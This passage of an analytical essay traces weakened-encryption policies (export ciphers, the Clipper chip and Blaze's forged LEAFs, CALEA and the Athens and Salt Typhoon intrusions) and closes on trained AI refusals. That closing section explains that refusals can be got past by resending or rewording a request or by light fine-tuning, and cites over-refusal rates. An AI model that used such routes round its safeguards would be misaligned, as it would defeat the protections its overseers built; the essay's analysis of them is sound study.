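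An attacker has to record about 1,000 connections, contact the server some 40,000 times and try about 2^50 keys to decrypt one of the recorded connections. One connection may be enough, since it can contain a password. Aviram and colleagues did the computation on rented Amazon machines in under eight hours for $440. The same computation would have taken about 43 years on the MIT student's $83,000 computer of 1996.

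Researchers found that 17% of HTTPS servers still supported SSL version 2, but 33% were vulnerable because many servers without it shared a key with one that supported it, such as the company's e-mail server. Among servers with trusted certificates, 22% were vulnerable. Some administrators had switched the old ciphers off, but a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let a visitor choose a cipher the server had not offered.

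| Attack | Leftover from the export rules | Vulnerable servers | Cost of the attack | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | Over 25% of HTTPS servers | $104 and 7.5 hours per key | A bug in the browser |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | 8.4% of the most popular HTTPS sites | A week per prime, then about 70 seconds per connection | A signature that left out the choice of cipher |
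| DROWN | 40-bit session keys | 33% of HTTPS servers | $440 and under 8 hours for one connection in 1,000 | An obsolete protocol that used the same key as TLS |

The percentages measure the share of servers that were open to attack, not how many people had their traffic read. The FREAK figures include servers whose visitors all had safe browsers.

### How far the export rules were to blame

In *Attack of the week*, Green concludes from FREAK that encryption backdoors are "never worth it". Adrian et al. and Aviram et al. are a little more cautious, warning that deliberately weakened encryption keeps doing damage even decades after a government has dropped the rules that led to it.

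The export rules were only one cause of these attacks. Nobody had required the weak suites for fifteen years, and no regulation required programmers to accept the wrong message or administrators to use one key for two protocols. Bruce Schneier blamed the wish to stay compatible with old software, telling Dark Reading, "Everyone wants backwards compatibility, so we're caught in that again and again" (*SSL DROWNs in yet another serious security flaw*).

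The same studies offer good evidence for his view, because they also found serious weaknesses that had nothing to do with export controls. One bug in Java's TLS software let an attacker skip most of the handshake and impersonate any website over an unencrypted connection. Old ciphers that nobody had weakened on purpose were also becoming unsafe. Adrian and colleagues estimate that special hardware costing about $13 million could do the preparatory work for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. With the right choice of prime, the hardware's owner could then eavesdrop on connections to about 18% of the most popular HTTPS sites.

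Without the export suites, a FREAK attacker would have had no 512-bit key to insert into the handshake, and a Logjam attacker would have had almost no servers to attack. The main version of DROWN was practical only because each search covered 40 bits. A faster version, which took less than a minute on one computer, would still have worked because it relied on a separate OpenSSL bug that also worked with strong ciphers.

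The rules also made mistakes more likely. Programmers must handle another sequence of messages correctly for each additional mode, and the FREAK bug was an error in handling a message that only the export version of RSA needed. Administrators usually have many years to replace a cipher that was strong when it was new. But the 512-bit keys were already breakable when the government relaxed the rules, so administrators had no safe period in which to retire them.

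The export rules were necessary for FREAK, Logjam and the main form of DROWN, but not sufficient. The attacks show that a weakened mode can outlast its purpose and harm people who never chose it, a risk that should have counted against the policy from the start. In 2015 the person at risk might have been an American with an up-to-date phone, visiting an American website whose owner had never heard of export ciphers. Whether the weakened mode was still worth having also depends on what the NSA learned from it in the 1990s.

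### Who can withdraw a weak mode

The government could repeal its rules and the TLS standard could advise against the old suites, but neither could remove those suites from other people's computers. Browser makers could repair their own programs. They soon issued updates against FREAK, and after Logjam they began to reject short primes. An up-to-date browser was little help against DROWN, because the weakness was on the server.

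Repairs went fastest where one company ran many servers. Most of the servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK seem to have belonged to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for other companies. These networks began switching off the export suites as soon as the attack became public. Durumeric and colleagues found that the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in about a week. Over the same days, the vulnerable share of the million most popular domains fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

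An AI service that answers some requests with a weaker model is in a similar position to Akamai. The developer runs the weaker model and can withdraw it for every user at once, without waiting for millions of administrators to act. The developer loses this advantage if it publishes a weakened model for download. While the weaker model is in use, it harms users by giving them worse answers, not by letting strangers read their conversations as a weak cipher does.

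## The Clipper chip: how it worked and why it was abandoned

Export rules could not stop an American company from selling strong encryption to Americans. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset. If both callers had one, the boxes digitized their voices and encrypted them with 56-bit DES, which was strong enough at the time to defeat a wiretap. According to Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the government feared criminals would buy the boxes, and the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). AT&T agreed to replace DES with the NSA's system and recalled the DES models, and the government agreed to buy many of the new boxes.

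The White House presented the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. It relied on key escrow, meaning the government would hold a copy of every chip's key. Companies did not have to use the chip, but products that contained it could be exported freely, while products with other ciphers as strong as DES rarely got an export licence. Officials also hoped that government orders would make Clipper the cheapest and most common choice. The Justice Department ordered 9,000 Clipper telephones and paid for them with property confiscated from criminals. In *The Metaphor Is the Key*, a legal analysis of the scheme, Froomkin (1995) objects that spending this money needed no approval from Congress, even though the decision could affect the privacy of most Americans.

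### From an encrypted call to a warrant

The chip's cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than that of DES, which gave it almost 17 million (2^24) times as many possible keys. The NSA kept the design secret and released it only inside tamper-resistant chips. To reassure the public, the government let a few outside experts study it. According to Kehl and colleagues, the experts estimated that it would take 36 years for breaking Skipjack by trying every key to become as cheap as breaking DES that way already was. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the estimate is consistent with the price of computing halving every eighteen months.

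Every chip contained two permanent keys, a family key that was the same in all chips and a unit key that was different in each one. When the manufacturer programmed a chip, one part of its unit key went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, and the other went to the Treasury Department.

Suppose, for example, that the unit key is 1011 and is split so that one agency holds 0110 and the other holds 1101. The unit key has a 1 where the two parts differ and a 0 where they match. An agency that knows only 0110 learns nothing about the unit key, because every four-bit key is still possible. The real unit key and its two parts were each 80 bits long.

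At the start of a call, the two boxes agreed on a new session key with the Diffie-Hellman method. Each box displayed a short code, and by reading it aloud the callers could check that nobody had inserted a third box between them. Then the chip sent the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a block of 128 bits with three parts:

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the sending chip | 32 bits | The police, to ask for the right unit key |
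| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Anyone with the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | The receiving chip, to check the LEAF |

The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. An agent with a warrant would decrypt a call as follows:

1. The agent records the call, including the LEAF.
2. The agent decrypts the LEAF with the family key and reads the serial number.
3. The agent sends the serial number to both agencies and certifies that a court has authorised the wiretap.
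4. Each agency sends its part of the unit key, and the agent combines them.
5. The agent uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

The agencies kept detailed records of the keys they released, which would discourage an agent from inventing a warrant, but they had no duty to verify what the agent certified. Froomkin also found that the safeguards were only internal directives from the Attorney General. A president could have changed them in secret, and a person whose key the agencies wrongly released apparently had no legal claim against them. The unit key never changed, so whoever obtained it could decrypt every recorded call from that telephone, including calls made before the warrant.

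### The case for escrow

In 1993 most Americans had no protection against eavesdropping on their telephones, fax machines or mobile phones. Clipper would have given them Skipjack, a stronger cipher than DES. It would have kept criminals, competitors and foreign spies from listening to their calls, while police with a warrant could still have listened, as they already could. The NSA had spent years developing Skipjack, and its officials could reasonably object to giving such a cipher to the people they were trying to overhear.

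The police got useful evidence from wiretaps. In 1993, 976 court-ordered wiretaps picked up about 1.7 million conversations, and the listeners described a fifth of them as incriminating. The FBI estimated that wiretaps contributed to 2,200 convictions a year, though nobody knows how many of those cases would have failed without the wiretaps.

The best argument for escrow is that many criminals would have used Clipper if it had become the normal choice. They already used ordinary telephones, knowing that the police could tap them. If Clipper had come built into most telephones, a drug dealer who wanted a different one would have had to buy it, and so would everyone the dealer called. Many people would not have bothered. This is a reply to the usual objection that no criminal would choose a telephone to which the government has the key, but it fails if most people never buy the chip.

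Whether the police needed escrow is less clear. By September 1994 the FBI could not name one investigation that encryption had hampered. In 2011 Blaze cited the government's latest annual count, in which investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and had obtained the evidence every time. He thought they had adapted, because the readable text or the key is usually on a computer they can access. The count leaves out cases in which the police expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin ten years later that criminals and terrorists were now using very strong encryption and that the agency's warnings had been right.

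### Blaze's forged LEAFs

The government could decrypt a call only if the sender's equipment had transmitted a genuine LEAF, so a chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that passed a test. Blaze decided to find out how good the test was. The NSA had invited him to its headquarters and given him prototypes of a plug-in computer card for encrypting e-mail and files. The card contained Capstone, a chip that handled LEAFs the same way Clipper did. To his surprise, the agency agreed that he could publish what he found.

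Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, explains that the receiving chip's test of the LEAF had to rely entirely on the checksum. The chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the 80 bits in the middle of the LEAF to check that they contained the session key. It could only calculate the expected checksum from the session key and other values both sides knew, and compare it with the one in the LEAF. This was enough to catch simple tricks. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and one in which Blaze had changed a single bit.

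But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheating sender could have a computer try random strings on the sender's own card, which applied the same test, until one passed. The receiving chip would accept that string too, and Skipjack would encrypt the conversation at full strength. An agent who decrypted the false LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and 80 meaningless bits.

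Each try took Blaze's card about 38 milliseconds, so the expected time was:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

This is an average. Because every try has the same chance of success, half of all searches would end within 29 minutes, and about one in twenty would take more than two hours. Sixty cards running in parallel would need about 42 seconds on average.

A 42-minute search is too long for a telephone call, and it cannot start early because the telephones agree on a new session key for each call. The delay matters much less for e-mail, faxes and stored files. Blaze built a program that encrypted files with false LEAFs and searched for them in the background, so its user would hardly notice the delay. Writing such a program took some expertise, but he expected that anyone could install a copy from the internet.

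Two people who both wanted to cheat did not need to search for a false LEAF. The sender could leave out the LEAF, and the receiver's computer could generate one and feed it to its own card. With minor changes to how the data was encrypted, the message still decrypted correctly. This method was harder to prevent, but it worked only if both sides had altered their software. A false LEAF found by searching was the greater threat to the scheme because it worked with anybody's equipment.

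The design mistake that allowed false LEAFs was one the NSA could have corrected. Blaze considered making the test slower, but two seconds per try would have annoyed honest users and multiplied a cheat's work by only about 50. A chip that shut down after too many bad LEAFs would have let a vandal disable other people's telephones by adding noise to the line. A longer checksum was a better solution. The LEAF had no spare room, but it could have carried 64 bits of the session key instead of 80, and the police could have found the other 16 by trying all 65,536 possibilities. This would have freed 16 bits to lengthen the checksum to 32, and finding a false LEAF with one card would then have taken about five years on average.

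Blaze sent a draft to the NSA, and somebody passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which ran the story at the top of its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, dated 2 June 1994, points out that the flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users and was impractical to exploit in telephone calls. Both points are correct, and Blaze had made them himself. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid police surveillance would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. This was a reasonable defence of the chip's engineering, but it conceded the critics' main point, that a criminal could easily avoid the scheme.

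### Why so few people wanted the chip

AT&T's box, the only product that ever used the Clipper chip, cost more than $1,000. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the price of a programmed chip alone at $26, and only one supplier sold it. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become fast enough to encrypt with software, which costs almost nothing to copy. PGP was free, and programmers released other free programs in response to Clipper, including some for telephone calls. Blaze thinks this difference in cost would have made the chip fail even if people had trusted it.

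Many people distrusted the Clipper chip. Cryptographers normally trust a cipher only after years of public attempts to break it have failed, and they could not examine Skipjack until the NSA published it in June 1998. The files of unit keys would also have been a prime target for foreign intelligence services. When NIST asked for public comments in 1993, two of the 320 it received were favourable. People who write to a standards agency are not typical of the public, but a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 also found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

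Customers abroad had another reason to refuse, because the American government would hold the keys to their telephones and decide when to use them. A German company that feared American industrial espionage gained nothing from a stronger cipher on those terms. Free export was therefore worth little to manufacturers, since few foreigners were likely to want the product.

Criminals could use the same alternatives as everybody else. Senator Patrick Leahy said at a hearing in 1994 that he doubted "any sophisticated criminal or terrorist organization" would use the one code to which the government held the keys. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an MIT course page, documents released in 1995 show that the FBI had privately concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the alternatives were illegal, and that it planned to seek a law banning them. Yet throughout 1994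 the administration assured people that it had no plans to control domestic encryption.

In terms of the displacement formula, the substitutes were at least as good for a criminal as Clipper (r was close to 1), so Clipper's usefulness against criminals depended almost entirely on s, the share who switched. A voluntary chip could keep s low only if it became so common that careless criminals used it without thinking, and Clipper never came close to being that common. A ban on other encryption would have made switching harder, but it would also have raised constitutional questions. Froomkin concluded that the voluntary scheme was probably legal, but that the constitutionality of compulsory escrow was "a distressingly close question".

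### Key recovery

The government kept pursuing key escrow for a time after it gave up on the chip. From 1995 it proposed escrow for software, with government-certified companies holding the keys. This became the key recovery that companies had to promise in return for the 56-bit licences of 1997 and 1998. Officials presented it as a service to customers who lost their keys and needed a spare.

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, examined this idea in May 1997. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), the updated edition of their report, argues that customers and the government wanted very different things. A company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost the original or left. It had no use for spare keys to telephone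 calls, because callers who lose a key can dial again. Nor did it need spare keys for digital signatures, since it could cancel a lost key and issue another. Copying a signature key even does harm, because the signature no longer proves who signed.

The recovery process differed too. In a company, an employee who has lost a key asks a manager who knows them, openly and during office hours. The government wanted keys for all encrypted data within two hours, at any time of day or night, without the owner's knowledge. Requests could have come from more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. For each one, a clerk at a recovery centre would have had to check that the officer and the court order were genuine, that the order was still in force, and that the key belonged to the right person. The clerk might not have had time to resolve any doubts before the two-hour deadline.

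Abelson and colleagues also explain why the stored keys were dangerous in themselves. Two telephones can normally destroy their session key at the end of a call, after which nobody, including the callers, can decrypt a recording of it. Key recovery makes this property, called forward secrecy, impossible, because some way to recover the key has to survive for as long as the police might want it. The simplest design encrypts every session key with the recovery centre's public key. This is cheap and easy to check, but a thief who steals the centre's one private key can read everything. Splitting the key between several centres makes theft harder, but it requires more staff and equipment and slows responses.

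Defenders of key recovery replied that companies were already building such products. The eleven experts answered that these served narrow purposes, mostly recovering stored business data, and that nobody had shown how to run a system securely on the scale the government wanted. They left open whether the benefits to the police might justify the risks. They showed that any such system creates new ways for keys to leak, but they didn't estimate how often that would happen, and their cost figure of "potentially many billions of dollars" is a guess. Still, the government was asking every user of encryption to accept the risk, and as of mid-1998 the experts knew of no proposal that had undergone the necessary analysis.

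### What ended the policy

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, and by January 1995 an analyst in the *Wall Street Journal* was calling the Clipper chip dead. Blaze himself says only that his paper may have hastened the chip's end, though Kehl and colleagues call his discovery the "final death blow." The government went on promoting escrow in other forms for at least three more years, and none of those proposals depended on a 16-bit checksum.

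Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed attributed Clipper's abandonment to industry's fear of losing sales abroad. Jarvis and Martin had asked 55 people for interviews, of whom about 30% replied and eleven agreed. They held the interviews by video in early 2021. The eleven were two former NSA officials, two other Clinton administration officials, an academic who had advised the FBI, two people from industry and four who had worked with privacy organisations.

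This sample is small and includes no members of Congress or judges. Jarvis and Martin warn that secrecy laws may have kept the officials from speaking freely, and that both sides had reputations to defend. Lobbyists are also likely to remember their own lobbying as effective. The most convincing witness is therefore Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption and had no lobbying success to claim. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

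McConnell's account also casts doubt on the role of the courts, which Richard George of the NSA had stressed. In 1996 a judge in California ruled that an encryption program's source code is speech protected by the Constitution, although a judge in Washington dismissed a similar case. McConnell recalled that the papers his committee sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned such cases as relevant to escrow. George worked on the technical side of the NSA and was further from the decision than McConnell.

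Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) give more weight to Congress. They argue that the White House withdrew because Congress would otherwise have passed a law against escrow. Several bills would have done roughly that, but others would have restricted encryption further, and none passed. The threat of a law may still have mattered. Its effect is hard to separate from industry's influence, because companies did much of their lobbying in Congress, where warnings about lost exports persuaded members who had no strong views on privacy.

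Foreign governments influenced the outcome more than a simple list of causes suggests. The United States wanted other countries to adopt escrow too, so that its companies would not be the only ones selling it. France supported the idea, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected it outright. Without an international agreement, American companies would have had to sell products with a key held in Washington in competition with European products that had no such key. These refusals made industry's warning much more credible, so foreign opposition and industry opposition are largely parts of the same explanation.

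Baker recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at the warning that escrowed products would not sell, and that nobody would have believed market research from the NSA. He thought a compromise might have been possible in which each country held the keys for products sold there, so that a Turkish customer would be subject only to Turkish courts. That would have removed one of foreign buyers' objections but none of the security risks. Nobody tried it, so it is not known how many foreign customers would have accepted escrow on those terms.

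## Wiretap access at phone companies and online services

In October 1994, while the White House was still promoting the Clipper chip, Congress gave the police another way to listen to telephone calls. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) requires telephone companies to build networks that let investigators with a court order tap a customer's calls. Clipper was abandoned within a few years, but CALEA remained in force, and regulators later extended it to internet providers.

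### What CALEA requires

In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress that digital networks were making it harder to pick out one person's calls. Bills on the subject had little support until FBI Director Louis Freeh spent much of his own time lobbying for one, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005).

Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls, copy them as they happen and send the copy to the police, along with the numbers the subscriber dials. It must do this without the subscriber noticing. The police cannot start a tap themselves, because an employee of the carrier has to switch on each one.

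The law does not cover "information services", which include messaging. It also does not require a carrier to decrypt what its customers have encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key.

Carriers were supposed to have wiretap access ready by October 1998. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 briefing, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, explains why they missed the deadline. The industry adopted a technical standard over the FBI's objections, and the FBI then asked for eleven more capabilities, such as hearing the people on hold in a conference call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, granted six and eventually moved the deadline to June 2002. Congress had authorised $500 million for the work, but the industry put the full cost at about $1.3 billion. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers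 and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

CALEA succeeded where Clipper failed mainly because it didn't depend on customers choosing to buy anything. Customers who disliked Clipper could decline to buy it, but carriers had to comply with CALEA and gave their subscribers no choice about it. The law bound companies that the FCC already regulated. It required changes to the switches, the computers that connect calls, which belong to the carrier, so one change covered every subscriber, including criminals who had never thought about wiretaps. The law also softened the industry's opposition by treating equipment from before 1995 as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it, unless the government paid to modify it. Foreign buyers had less reason to object than they had with Clipper, because many governments wanted the same function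 in their own networks.

### The Athens interceptions

An intruder can exploit a phone switch's ability to copy calls for the police. From around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005, somebody listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and the mayor of Athens. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the case.

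Vodafone's switches came from Ericsson, whose wiretapping system combined software that copied calls with a management program where staff entered authorised taps, which it kept on record. Vodafone Greece had not bought the management program, but a software update in 2003 had installed the copying software anyway. The intruders added software that made it send copies of chosen calls to prepaid phones. Their software also hid its own activity, and without the management program Vodafone had no second record that might have exposed the extra taps.

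Vodafone found out by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and made a mistake that stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers investigated the failures and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone promptly removed it, which warned the intruders and made them much harder to trace.

This is good evidence that built-in access is dangerous, because the intruders used the wiretap function itself. Without it, they would have had to write software to copy calls inside a very complicated switch. Vodafone Greece was not using the function, so the people at risk gained nothing from it, as with the export ciphers that remained in web servers.

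### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage group that broke into telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere. The FBI began investigating in 2024. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the group got into at least nine American carriers and dozens abroad. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) cites a senior FBI official who said the hackers had taken records of who called whom, mostly for people around Washington. In a limited number of cases, the official said, they had also targeted particular people to read their text messages and listen to their calls.

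At several carriers, the hackers reached the systems that hold wiretap requests. A foreign intelligence service could use those requests to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. But the hackers did not necessarily get in through these systems. A senior FBI official says in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that at two of the victims, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA equipment.

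Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence against built-in access than the Athens case. Carriers keep call records for their own purposes and handle most calls in a form they can read, so the hackers would have found plenty to steal without any wiretap law. CALEA added to the exposure by putting the government's list of targets in a predictable place inside badly defended networks. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that a federal cybersecurity agency had warned the government four years earlier about "perilous" weaknesses in the networks, in a report that the government withheld.

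In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to protect their networks against intruders. The privacy group EPIC (2025) lobbied to keep the ruling, but the FCC withdrew it that November. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, told a CyberScoop (2026) conference that Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat to government and business.

In December 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the keys exist only on the devices of the people talking. A carrier can copy only the encrypted text of such a message, which neither Chinese hackers nor the FBI can read without the keys.

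### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

The annual wiretap reports of the U.S. Courts have counted encryption since 2000. The table adds state and federal wiretaps together.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Police met encryption | Police could not read the messages | Unreadable, as a share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 | 0.1% |
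| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 220 | 192 | 7% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

For more than a decade, encryption caused the police little trouble. The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) used the 2015 wiretap figures to argue that officials were exaggerating. That was a fair reading at the time, but the number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption then rose from 7 in 2015 to 57 in 2016 and 343 in 2019. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016, which probably explains part of the rise, although the wiretap reports do not list the apps involved.

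Few of these suspects had to look for a way around CALEA. They moved to messaging apps along with everybody else, and CALEA did not cover those apps, which used strong encryption by default. In the displacement formula, s rose because ordinary habits changed. The export controls had benefited in the 1990s from the same tendency to use whatever was standard.

The 2025 share of unreadable wiretaps may be too low, because prosecutors report the encryption figures and had filed nothing for 329 of that year's 1,735 wiretaps. Excluding those, the share is about 35%. The share rose from 2024 partly because there were fewer wiretaps overall. The Drug Enforcement Administration's count alone fell from 1,157 to 416, after it cleared a backlog in 2024. The number of unreadable wiretaps also fell.

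The wiretap reports exclude foreign intelligence wiretaps and those to which one party to the conversation consented, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). They also exclude wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption, and they don't cover the contents of locked phones. In the six months to March 2016, the FBI could not unlock about 500 of the roughly 4,000 devices sent for analysis, a spokesman told Motherboard.

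Other omissions could make the problem look worse than it is. A wiretap counts as encrypted whether the police lost one message or all of them, and the reports do not show whether this made the investigation fail. Reported arrests from wiretaps rose from 4,448 in 2015 to 5,633 in 2025, although the number of wiretaps fell by more than half. Encryption now blocks a large share of wiretaps, but these figures do not show how many criminals go free because of it.

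### The British order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government used the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 to secretly order Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The act forbids a company to reveal that it has received such an order, but the *Washington Post* reported this one in February.

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can hand over their contents when it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on an option called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. The order reportedly covered users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the option to new users in Britain on 21 February 2025 rather than build a way to read the protected backups. It could not switch the option off for existing users because it did not have their keys, so it said they would have to do it themselves.

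In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September, this time for the backups of British users only. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable to new users in Britain at that point.

The police argue that a judge should decide whose messages investigators may read, and that a company should not be able to make a warrant useless by changing a setting. Parliaments gave the police the power to intercept communications and have not voted to take it away. The wiretap figures show that the police are already losing access to communications. The police can also point out that Apple already holds the keys to ordinary backups, and that millions of customers accept the risk this creates.

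The best-known reply from engineers is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Its fifteen authors were the eleven experts who had criticised key recovery in 1997 and four others, including Susan Landau and Matthew Green. The paper repeats the objections to stored keys and adds that police access would require complicated features that are hard to test, partly because their use is secret. A company that gave one government access would also find it hard to refuse others. The first British order, which applied worldwide, showed that this problem was real.

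The engineers can reply to the point about ordinary backups that Advanced Data Protection is optional, and that its users include journalists and politicians with good reason to fear a break-in at Apple. A criminal careful enough to turn it on can also back up a phone to a home computer, so an order against the feature mostly affects people who are law-abiding or able to avoid the order.

*Keys Under Doormats* asks governments for a detailed proposal that engineers could examine, but does not estimate how often police access would lead to a break-in. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, outlined such a proposal. A messaging service would silently add an investigator to a conversation, as if to a group chat, without changing the encryption. This would avoid storing spare keys, but the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation,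 and anyone who took control of the service could add a listener of their own.

The engineers have the better argument against access to everyone's encrypted messages, because it puts all users at risk and the Athens case shows that the risk is real. Their argument is weaker when an operator already holds the keys for its own reasons. For example, a warrant for an ordinary iCloud backup adds little to the existing risk.

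### What the operator gains and what it has to guard

Whoever runs a service can apply a control to all its users without asking them, and can change it later. Carriers added the FBI's extra capabilities to switches that were already in use, and Apple withdrew an option from a whole country in a day. But the control doesn't reach people who switch to another service. Suspects who moved to WhatsApp avoided CALEA without having to buy one of the encrypted phones that some companies sell to criminals.

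The same central position helps an intruder. In Athens, altering only a few switches was enough to tap the phones of the country's leaders. Requiring an employee to approve each tap is a partial defence, because it leaves a record that others can check. This works only if the intruder cannot also change the record, so the company should keep the lists of approved taps and running taps on separate systems and have somebody compare them. The records also need protection from being read, because a list of wiretaps is valuable to the people on it. A company that monitors a hosted AI model for misuse has a similar problem, since its logs can contain users' medical questions, business plans and unpublished code.

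## Refusals and data filtering: safeguards trained into a model

An AI developer can build a restriction into a model's weights, so that every copy of the model includes it. Developers usually do this by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous information to output.

### How developers train refusals

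A model that has only been through the main stage of training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant. People or other models write sample answers to thousands of requests, and the model trains on these until it produces similar answers. The samples include refusals of dangerous requests, but also full answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, because the model might otherwise refuse them.

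The next step is preference training. Reviewers see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores are meant to predict the reviewers' choices:

probability that a reviewer prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a refusal scores two points more than a helpful answer to the same dangerous request, the formula predicts that reviewers will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its earlier version, because otherwise it starts producing strange text that happens to score well.

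Reviewers' choices show what they preferred but not why, so developers have also begun to train models on written policies. OpenAI described one such method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model first sees the policy along with a request and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. The developer keeps the good examples, removes the policy text from them and trains the model on what remains of them, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted. In a second round, another model that can read the policy scores new answers. This method should help most with borderline requests, where the right answer depends on a distinction that the policy states but examples may not make clear.

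### Why a refusal is not a lock

In the ideal case, preference training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(d/β), where d is how many more points a refusal scores than a helpful answer and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model.

Suppose a model refuses a certain request one time in ten before this training, so the odds of refusal are 1 to 9. If d/β is 7, training multiplies the odds by about 1,100, and the model then refuses 99.2% of the time. But if the model generates each reply at random, a user who sends the same request a hundred times still has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

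The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate why wording matters. Training may push the model much less strongly towards refusing a request that looks very different from the training examples. If d/β is only 2 for the new wording, the model refuses 45% of the time. A password check doesn't have this weakness, because it compares what the user typed with the right password, and rewording a request doesn't produce a match.

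The dangerous knowledge also stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

### How often current models refuse

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for them gives 2026 figures for several Claude models from a test covering 16 kinds of misuse in seven languages. Half of the test is harmful requests, and half is harmless questions on the same sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran it once on the bare model and once with the system prompt of its website claude.ai, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation.

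| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, bare model | The same, on claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, bare model | The same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

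Wrong refusals are now rare. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 would refuse about 0.34% of harmless questions on these subjects, and presumably far fewer on everyday ones. The system prompt cut its failures on harmful requests to about an eleventh but caused those few extra refusals. However, the system prompt is not part of the weights, so anyone running a copy of the model could leave it out and would then get the bare model's rates of failure and wrong refusal.

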